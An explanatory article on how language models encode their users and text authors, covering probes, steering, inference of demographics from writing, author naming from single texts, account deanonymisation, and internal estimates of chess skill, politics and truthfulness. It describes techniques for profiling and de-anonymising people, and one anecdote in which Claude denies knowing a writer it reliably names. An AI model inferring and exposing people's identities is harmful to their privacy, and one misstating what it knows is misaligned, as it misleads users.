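# How Language Models Represent Their Users and the Authors of Text

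## What does it mean for a language model to represent its user?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A person's vocabulary, spelling and the assumptions behind their questions give clues about who they are. A network that predicts text well can infer a good deal from these clues, including the writer's likely age, education and skill, and its answers can change accordingly. Researchers use the term user model for what the network's internal state encodes about the person in the conversation. "Model" here means a representation of the user, not the language model. The broader term author representation covers what the network encodes about whoever wrote the text it is processing, whether a chatbot user or a novelist.

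A user types "my python thing says list index out of range, what do i do" to a chatbot. The error message means that the user's Python program tried to access an item beyond the end of a list. The chatbot explains what a list is, and then how to check its length. A professional programmer would find this explanation tedious, but the user never said they were a beginner.

The network receives this message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its only output is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, building the reply one token at a time.

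Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe two phases of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. In post-training, or chat training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing assistant turns that are helpful and accurate. The chat is still a document that the network continues. The user's message is part of that document, and the network generates the assistant's part.

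### Why predicting text rewards guessing the writer

Pretraining documents mostly come without a description of their authors, but who wrote a document bears on how it goes on. Continuing a forum thread well, as Marks and colleagues point out, takes some grasp of the participants' goals and writing styles. Probability theory gives the point an exact form:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

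Here *a* is a kind of author. P(a | text) is the probability, given the text so far, that an author of that kind wrote it, and P(next | a, text) is the probability that such an author would continue with a particular token. The prediction is an average over kinds of author, weighted by how probable each kind is given the text.

In an invented example, every writer is either a novice or an expert, and the two groups ask equally many questions. The opening words "my python thing" are four times as likely from a novice, so they raise the probability of a novice from 0.5 to 0.8. A novice continues with "says" 30% of the time and an expert only 5%, since experts tend to write that a program "raises" an error. The formula then gives "says" a probability of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. A predictor that ignored the opening words and kept both weights at 0.5 would give it 0.175. Training penalises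 a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "says", the penalty is 2 bits for the first predictor and about 2.5 bits for the second.

The estimate of the author changes with every token. The word "says" increases the probability of a novice to 0.96. If the writer had chosen "raises", which novices use 1% of the time and experts 20%, that probability would have dropped to 0.17. Averaged over the possible next words (with everything except "says" and "raises" lumped together), taking the author into account reduces the prediction loss at this position by only about a twentieth of a bit. Pretraining adds up these reductions over the whole collection of training text.

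Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generalized the formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, replacing the sum over authors with an integral over hidden "concepts" that govern a document. They proved that if the concepts are distinct enough, an ideal predictor converges on the right one as its input includes more examples.

The formula is a theorem that holds for any way of sorting authors into kinds, but it describes only what an ideal predictor outputs, not how a real network produces its outputs. A network might approximate the ideal predictor's outputs through a large number of word associations, without ever computing P(a | text) as a separate quantity. Finding out whether a network computes this quantity requires examining its internals.

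In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) looked for a representation of the author in a small network trained on a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The training data was 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, and each article had a single unnamed author. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the initial state to the average for type A articles, and the network produced type A propositions 89% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is unsurprising, since the first few propositions of an article nearly reveal its author's type. The intervention is stronger evidence that the network represents the author, because changing the state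 changed which type of author the network imitated.

Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary prose in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A teacher network generated the text while a hidden variable with eight possible values biased its choice of words. The variable, which did not represent an author, moved to a neighbouring value about every twenty tokens. Jerpelea trained a small student network on this text and compared its internal state with the exact probabilities of the eight values, updated by Bayes' rule as the text went on. A linear readout of the state identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and about 12.5% for random guessing. A second student, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random, still reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current value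 in the recent words, and a smaller part from having learned how the variable moves.

In a chat, the network generates the assistant's words and no longer the user's, so the user now matters because a fitting reply depends on who asked. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that post-training on human ratings rewards answers that suit the rater, and therefore also rewards an accurate model of the user. Whether the chatbot reuses its base model's representations of authors is an empirical question. Marks and colleagues collect evidence that internal features mostly keep their meaning through post-training, but they warn that the reused features may also be the easiest to interpret, which would bias the evidence toward reuse.

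### Activations, probes and steering

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are networks made up of layers, several dozen in a large one. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of numbers called activations. This list has 768 numbers in Jerpelea's student and thousands in large networks. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a token's running vector, its residual stream, as a communication channel that the layers share, with each component reading from it, computing something and adding the result back.

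A mechanism called attention lets the vector at each token use information from the vectors at earlier tokens, but not later ones. In the Python chat, the vector at "thing" can carry what "my python" suggests about the writer, and the vectors at the end of the message can carry the combined evidence. The model produces its answer from the last position. Laubrock (2026) concludes in *Represented but misread* that information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow it.

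A linear probe tests whether an activation vector carries a given attribute. A researcher collects messages from writers of known skill, records the vector *h* at a chosen layer and token for each message, and fits a logistic classifier:

P(novice | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe changes only the weights *w* and the constant, not the network.

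The same kind of classifier can also use word counts alone, without a language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares such a classifier with probes that detect unsafe requests. In the Python chat, word counts might predict the user's expertise fairly well, since the word "thing" by itself hints at a beginner. For this reason, Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score has no fixed meaning until one knows how well the input alone predicts the attribute.

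Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the network generates its reply, the researcher replaces the vector *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains *v* by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, for example "hate" from "love". A common variant, which *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) sets out, subtracts the average over many examples of one kind from the average over many examples of the other. For the Python chat, *v* could run from the average novice message to the average expert message. If adding it makes the explanation of lists vanish from the reply, something along that direction affects the answer. It need not be skill. Expert messages may also differ from novice ones in tone and length, and *v* carries those differences too.

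### Three claims about representation

The statement that a network "represents" its user can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model represents an attribute of its user if the attribute is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's activations. The activations are computed from the message, so a probe may be able to predict anything the message reveals, whether or not the model uses it.

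To say that a model uses an attribute is to say that the attribute's encoding in the activations affects the reply, so the reply would differ if the activations encoded something else. Laubrock's experiments show that activations can encode an attribute that the model's answers don't use, and that post-training can either help or hinder its use. Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers somewhat worse on average. In a companion test on whether statements with and without negation were true, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that.

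The claim that a model represents an individual person is stronger still. Suppose a probe's output shifts to "wealthy" when a user mentions a Rolls-Royce. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether such a probe tracks the user or only the user's words. They compared messages in which the user owns a car with messages in which George's friend owns it, using brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce. A probe that responds the same way to both is tracking expensive cars, not the user's wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as evidence for a user model.

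Even an estimate that belongs to the right speaker may be only a group label that the network assigns from a single cue. Such a label can have a large effect on the answer, so evidence that the network uses an estimate does not show that it represents this particular user. A representation of this user would tie several attributes to the same person, keep them through the conversation, and change in response to better evidence. If the person who wrote the Python message later mentions fifteen years of writing compilers, the estimate of their skill should rise and stay high, however casually they type.

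### What the network takes to be true

Suppose whoever wrote the Python message is actually a professional typing in haste on a phone, but the model's reply treats them as a beginner. A probe that outputs "expert" would correctly describe the person's skill, but it would not identify whatever in the model led it to reply as if to a beginner.

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce try to identify what a language model assumes about its user. They define the model's "revealed belief" as the value of a user attribute that its answers presuppose, and they establish it by asking the model follow-up questions. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate, an answer in euros presupposes that the user is from France, or at least the euro area, even if they are actually from elsewhere. If a user asks about renewing a driver's licence and the model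 mentions an office in Tokyo, the answer presupposes that the user is in Japan. "Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern in the answers and implies no inner life.

Whether a probe should predict a user's true attributes or the model's estimate of them matters most when that estimate is wrong. A probe trained on true attributes will use anything in the activations that correlates with them, including information that never affects an answer. A wrong estimate can do harm, as when a chatbot takes an expert for a novice and withholds technical detail. If we scored probes against the true attributes, we would mark a probe wrong for correctly detecting this mistake.

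Revealed beliefs are defined by behaviour alone, so even a table of canned replies would have them. Answers can also reflect a default, since the networks tend to assume the United States when nothing indicates the user's country. Choi and colleagues therefore propose two tests for any readout of the user model. The readout should agree with the revealed belief, and an intervention that shifts the readout to another value should shift the answers to match. They concede that passing both tests does not identify the network's "true" representation, which may not be well defined.

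### The proposal to display the user model

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards. Cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, they argued, but a chatbot gives its user only words. They conjectured that two parts of a network's internal state would matter in almost every application: its model of the user (the "user model") and its model of itself (the "system model"). The dashboard would show the state of both in real time, next to the conversation.

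Viégas and Wattenberg's leading example came from Portuguese, in which speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user who wanted help with clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that a gender feature inside the network had changed its value, and that the feature also exists in English conversations, where grammar seldom reveals it. But they granted that any good predictor of the training text, even a giant table of word statistics, would make the same switch. The Portuguese forms reveal a belief in Choi and colleagues' sense, but they don't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to that belief.

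The user model in this proposal includes more than facts such as age or country. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote "You have not been a good user", Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that the sentence reflected an internal judgement of the user. The user model could also include the user's mental state, though they expected critical parts of the model to be much more down-to-earth. They defined the system model loosely as any feature tied to the network's overall behaviour, such as whether it is producing fiction or non-fiction, and did not claim that it involved consciousness.

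In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument tentative and untested. They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. Two years later, in *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cited work from their own laboratory that had fitted probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In their view, a few dimensions that people can read and that predictably affect the output would be enough for a useful gauge, even without a full account of a network's internals.

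## How much can a model tell about a writer from text alone?

The most direct way to test what a model can infer about a writer is to ask it. The researcher gives the model a text, asks who wrote it or what kind of person did, and checks the answer. This requires no access to the model's activations.

### Age, gender and other attributes

In 2024, researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, tried this with essays that users of the dating site OKCupid had written in 2012. The data also recorded each user's gender, age and other details, so the researchers knew the correct answers. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, about 300 words by each person and a question such as "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?" Most tests covered 300 people. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, and scored these probabilities with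 the Brier score:

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability given to label *k*, and oₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. If the model gives "female" 80% for a woman's essay, it scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The same answer for a man's essay scores 1.28, and an even split scores 0.5 in either case. The baseline in the table uses only the frequency of each label, not the essay.

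| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | Brier after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

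The model did much better than the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity, but worse on sexual orientation. Most of the users were straight, and the model must have labelled many of them gay or bisexual. The researchers then calibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right. This brought the Brier score for orientation below the baseline but raised accuracy only to 70%, so the model had mainly been overconfident.

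Explicit clues explain little of the accuracy for gender. When the researchers removed essays containing words that indicated the author's gender, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. It was still 80% on student essays too recent to be in the training data.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on 520 profiles from the forum site Reddit, with 5,814 comments in total. The models had to guess sex, age, location, birthplace, relationship status, education, occupation and income. In one example, GPT-4 infers that a writer lives in Melbourne because they complain about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of 1,066 labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income.

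Two people took 112 hours to produce the labels, at an estimated cost of $2,250, while GPT-4 took under half an hour and cost about $20. But the labels were guesses, so the 85.5% measures agreement with human readers, who could also search the web and see which forums a comment came from. Staab and colleagues scored GPT-4 only on labels the readers were fairly sure of, which leaves out people whose writing revealed little about them.

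A high score for sex could also reflect a sample with more of one sex than the other. On a separate set of 1,900 Twitter users whose sex was known, evenly split between men and women, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. The best system in an earlier competition, trained specifically for the task, had reached 82% on similar data.

GPT-4 could also guess well without any prose. Staab and colleagues gave it a few census facts about New Yorkers born abroad, such as their district and income, and it predicted their birthplace and gender almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. A correct guess about a writer may therefore rest on what is common in a group rather than anything distinctive in the text. To prevent this, *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids guesses from stereotypes and allows the answer "Unknown", though a model may not comply.

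GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating language-model agents, extracted attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's because the test data differ. Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles they used private to protect the people in them, so researchers often have to use substitutes such as SynthPAI, which *SPARC* (2026) describes as over 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people. Progress since 2023 is easier to see in the harder task of naming the author.

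### Truesight

The pseudonymous researcher janus uses the word "truesight" for a model's ability to infer things about the author of a text, including the author's name. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023, still updated) files the ability under stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, but also includes models that work out where a photograph was taken and models that recognise their own writing. In an early case, janus showed that the base model of GPT-4 could name Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment.

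In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same result for the column on a friend's computer, so her account details probably didn't give her away.

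Less prominent writers got similar results. Stevens (2026), who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, reported in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from his writing, even though Claude denied knowing who he was. Identifying the columnist Megan McArdle took 1,132 words from an unpublished novel, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

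Piper also found that Claude could not name friends of hers who had published little, though it sometimes named other people from the same circle. She attributed this to friends picking up each other's writing habits. One reader suggested instead that Claude was guessing Piper because she was known for testing models this way. Another reader at first got several wrong names, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

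The results also changed between versions. The follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task more often than 4.7 and never named the post's author when it did guess. Anecdotes like these show that a model can sometimes name an author, but they give no error rate, and people the model fails to name have less reason to write about it.

### Author identification at scale

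In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could identify the writers of 18,677 texts. Each model saw one text at a time, with no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Most of the texts were peer reviews, the usually unsigned reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. The largest set came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The table shows how often each model named the right person or, for research papers, any co-author.

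| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
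| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

The ICML result is the strongest evidence. It covers 3,342 reviewers, who wrote fewer than five reviews each on average, so a model that always gave the same name would score close to zero. The other private reviews came from only six people, so one recognisable writer could shift that score considerably. The score for published reviews is low partly because many of them were apparently written by AI. A detector flagged about half, and when those were excluded, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

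Fable 5.2 is still wrong about most Reddit comments, but its stated confidence helps separate right guesses from wrong ones. On the public texts, it gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers.

### Memory, fame and topic

A model might name an author because it had memorised the text along with the byline. This is very unlikely for the ICML reviews, since neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. The published texts all appeared after the release of Opus 5.5, which still named 17% of the Reddit users. Staab and colleagues had checked for memorisation by giving models the first part of a Reddit comment and asking for the rest. The models did not reproduce the originals, apart from web addresses, jokes and similar common material.

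The models do need to have learned about the author in training, however. Fable 5.2 named only 4% of story writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, but half of those with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there. On Reddit, it named 2% of users with no posts in the forum over the previous year and 69% of those with more than 500. Success seems to depend more on how much of a person's writing was in the training data than on fame. Desai and colleagues could not inspect that data, so they had the models rate their familiarity with each name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it gave the top rating, and none by people it rated as unknown.

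Separating style from topic is harder, because a specialist's subject may leave only a few possible authors. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 either keywords or the title and abstract of 34 papers, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of papers when given keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to name an author, it was right for 76%. The full text adds style, but also technical detail and citations, and people tend to cite themselves. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the published reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

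To test style more directly, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise each author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%, so it was relying mostly on content there. On the six people's private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, which suggests that wording mattered much more in the reviews.

An imitation test gives some evidence that Opus 5.5 stores information about particular people. Given only a username and a forum, the model wrote comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then tried to name the user from each imitation. It named the intended user for 45% of the 166 users it was very familiar with and had already identified from real comments, but for none of the 149 it was unfamiliar with and had not identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader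 might not find them convincing.

### Linking anonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues studied a related task, de-anonymisation, in which the model can compare an anonymous account with other records. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. After removing names and links from the forum accounts, they tried to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000. Language models summarised the accounts, searched for similar ones and compared the best candidates. The system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles when the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

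The system mostly used what people had written about themselves, such as their jobs and interests, rather than their writing style. The single-text tests are therefore better evidence of what a network represents about an author. People who publicly link their accounts are also probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous.

In this test every profile had a matching account. An investigator often cannot assume that, and the proportion of people who do have a match, π, strongly affects how far a match can be trusted:

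Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Among people who have a match, TPR is the share the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom the system proposes one. Suppose TPR is 50%, and FMR and FPIR are both 1%. If everyone has a match, 98% of the proposed matches are correct. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33% of the proposed matches are correct.

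In a further test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could find about 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To do that, the method must falsely match no more than about one in a million people who have no match. They tested 5,000 such people, far too few to establish a rate that low.

### Whether models do this unasked

All of these tests involved asking the model about the author. Users rarely ask a chatbot to guess who they are, and a correct answer on request does not show that the model would make the same inference without being asked, let alone that it would treat the person differently as a result.

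The prompts also gave the task before the text. The OKCupid prompt began with an instruction to help determine information about authors, and Staab and colleagues' prompt began by proposing a guessing game. Since a model's activations at each token can depend on all earlier tokens, the model may have processed these texts differently from an ordinary message.

Some of the inference also seems to happen in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though this group had only 19 accounts. In an ordinary chat, a model has little reason to put that effort into identifying the user.

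A failure to answer is just as hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 may have lost the ability to recognise authors whom 4.7 could name, or its training may have discouraged it from naming them. Laubrock's experiments showed that a model's activations can carry information about a text's author that the model does not use in its answers. To find out what a model infers without being asked, researchers have to read its activations on text with no question about the author.

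## Do models hold internal estimates of an author's skill, politics or reliability?

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas gives a general reason to expect a network's activations to encode something about a text's writer, even when nobody asks about the writer. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes a text to carry it out. The writer's beliefs and goals therefore limit how the text can continue. Andreas imagines a text presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly any training documents defend this view, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who holds it would believe.

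Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then affect the words the models predict, much as a writer's intentions affect what they write. His evidence came from the toy encyclopedia and a few published experiments, which he described as showing limited parts of a writer's mental state.

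The idea that training produces such representations is only a hypothesis. Andreas points out that attempts to learn other hidden variables from raw text, such as grammatical structure, often arrive at the wrong values. A network could also use a running summary of the text instead.

Andreas gives the example of a unit in a neural network and takes it to encode a reviewer's intention to praise or criticise, but it could instead encode how positive the words have been so far. Radford and colleagues found the unit in 2017, in a network they had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. It was one of 4,096 units, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. When the researchers held it at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later found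 a single direction with a similar causal role across a range of models. The reviewer's intention and the tone of the words nearly always agree in a review, so neither the unit's accuracy nor the effect of changing its value shows which of the two it encodes.

A model's estimate of an author, unlike a summary of the text, should apply to subjects the text has not yet covered and stay the same when the author reports an opposing view.

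### Chess players' ratings

Unlike most texts, chess games come with a reliable measurement of their authors. Online players have an Elo rating, calculated from their results against other players, and game databases list it with each game. Researchers can also measure a network's skill by having it play against a chess program. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used both measurements.

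Karvonen trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. Their only task was to predict the next character in a string of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They received no rules, no picture of the board and no ratings. The larger one still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy.

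Karvonen then trained a probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Even a guess near the middle would usually have been close, because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900. In a clearer test, the probe had to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% for the random one.

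A network with random weights has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the moves. The 69.3% therefore roughly measures how much a probe can learn from the game record when the network is untrained. The other 21 points come from something the network learned in training.

Karvonen tested whether the network used this information by steering it with a skill vector, the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak players. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. The table gives their win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

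| Network and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence, because almost any damage to the activations would make a network play worse, although Karvonen limited the damage by choosing strengths at which over 98% of moves stayed legal. The improvement after addition is much harder to explain as damage, and it is largest in games that begin with random moves. Karvonen suggests that such an opening looks like the work of weak players, so the network continues as weak players would. Consistent with this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill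 vector would then counteract the low-skill estimate and restore some of the network's ability.

These results are good evidence that the network infers a level of skill and uses it, but weaker evidence that it attributes the skill to a player. No player chose the 20 random moves, so in those games "low skill" can only summarise how bad the moves have been. Lichess also tends to pair players with similar ratings, so a probe for White's rating could succeed by measuring the standard of play across both sides. Games between badly mismatched players would be a better test, since a network that tracks the players should hold a high estimate for one and a low estimate for the other.

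*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a skill estimate can change a network's moves without changing its knowledge of chess. The paper studies Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and receives the players' ratings as part of its input. It uses over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the rating is low and finds the best move when it is high. If a low rating stopped the network from representing threats, probes for those threats should fail at low ratings. But probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating.

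Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, so the low-rating activations must already have contained much of the information needed for a better move, and the rating had mainly changed how the network used it.

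Maia-2 receives the rating, so it offers no evidence that networks infer one. In its successor, Maia-3, the designers even fixed the form of the representation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula for a player with rating *k*:

eₖ = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Each rating is a point on a line between two learned vectors. Karvonen's networks received no ratings as input, but they learned from moves alone a direction that works similarly.

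### Lawmakers' politics

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a similar direction running from liberal to conservative in three small open chat models (Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna). Their ground truth was DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes.

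The researchers wrote 552 prompts, one for each person with a score in the 2019–2021 US Congress, including the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by that person and ended with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generated any text. They then fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head, a unit that carries out attention within a layer. Llama-2 has 1,024 attention heads.

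Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half. They scored it with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual scores rank the lawmakers in the same order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The best head in each model reached about 0.85, while probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall.

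Party membership alone could account for much of this. In a Congress with two equally large parties whose scores do not overlap, a probe that got everyone's party right but ordered the members of each party at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.75. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12, and the gap between the party averages of 1/4 and 3/4 contributes 1/16 of that, which gives (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75. The real probes did better, so they probably captured some differences within parties, but their margin over this baseline is much smaller than their margin over shuffled scores.

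The models might also have memorised the lawmakers' published scores, since the prompts contained little besides a name. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant by the company Ad Fontes Media. News outlets have no voting records, so the probes must have found something more general than memorised voting scores.

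The direction also affected what the models wrote. Kim and colleagues added it to the activations, at various strengths, while the models wrote statements on nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the statements, and the researchers first checked that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people of mixed politics. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The intervention worked best on immigration and abortion. It also worked on a car workers' strike that took place after Llama-2's training data ended, so it did not depend on opinions about the strike in that data.

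None of this requires an estimate of the author. Kim and colleagues applied a probe to each word of an essay on immigration that Mistral had written. The probe's reading was liberal while the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative while it described the problems. A writer's politics don't change when they present both sides, so the probe was tracking the viewpoint expressed at each point in the essay. This is useful for monitoring slant, but it is not a stable estimate of who is writing.

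The prompts also told the models whose statement to write, so the models didn't need to infer anyone's politics from their prose. The experiment shows that the models associate well-known names with a political direction and use that direction when they write. A single political direction may be too simple a description. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that one axis can mix up separate concepts, and they extend the analysis to several dimensions.

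### Truthful and untruthful sources

The web contains both true and false statements, and a model trained on it has no labels to tell them apart. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that the model can still learn the difference by grouping sources. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share many beliefs and a formal style. The researchers call these shared features a truthful persona. They hypothesize that a model infers from a text whether a truthful persona is likely to have produced it, and continues the text accordingly.

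If so, it should be possible to predict whether an answer will be true before the model writes it. Joshi and colleagues tested this by asking the chat model Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations on each question, let it answer, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. A linear probe on the question's activations predicted the verdict with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right) and an accuracy of at most about 70%. On a sample of the questions, the judge rated only 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful, so the probe did only modestly better than always predicting "untruthful", which would be right about 61% of the time.

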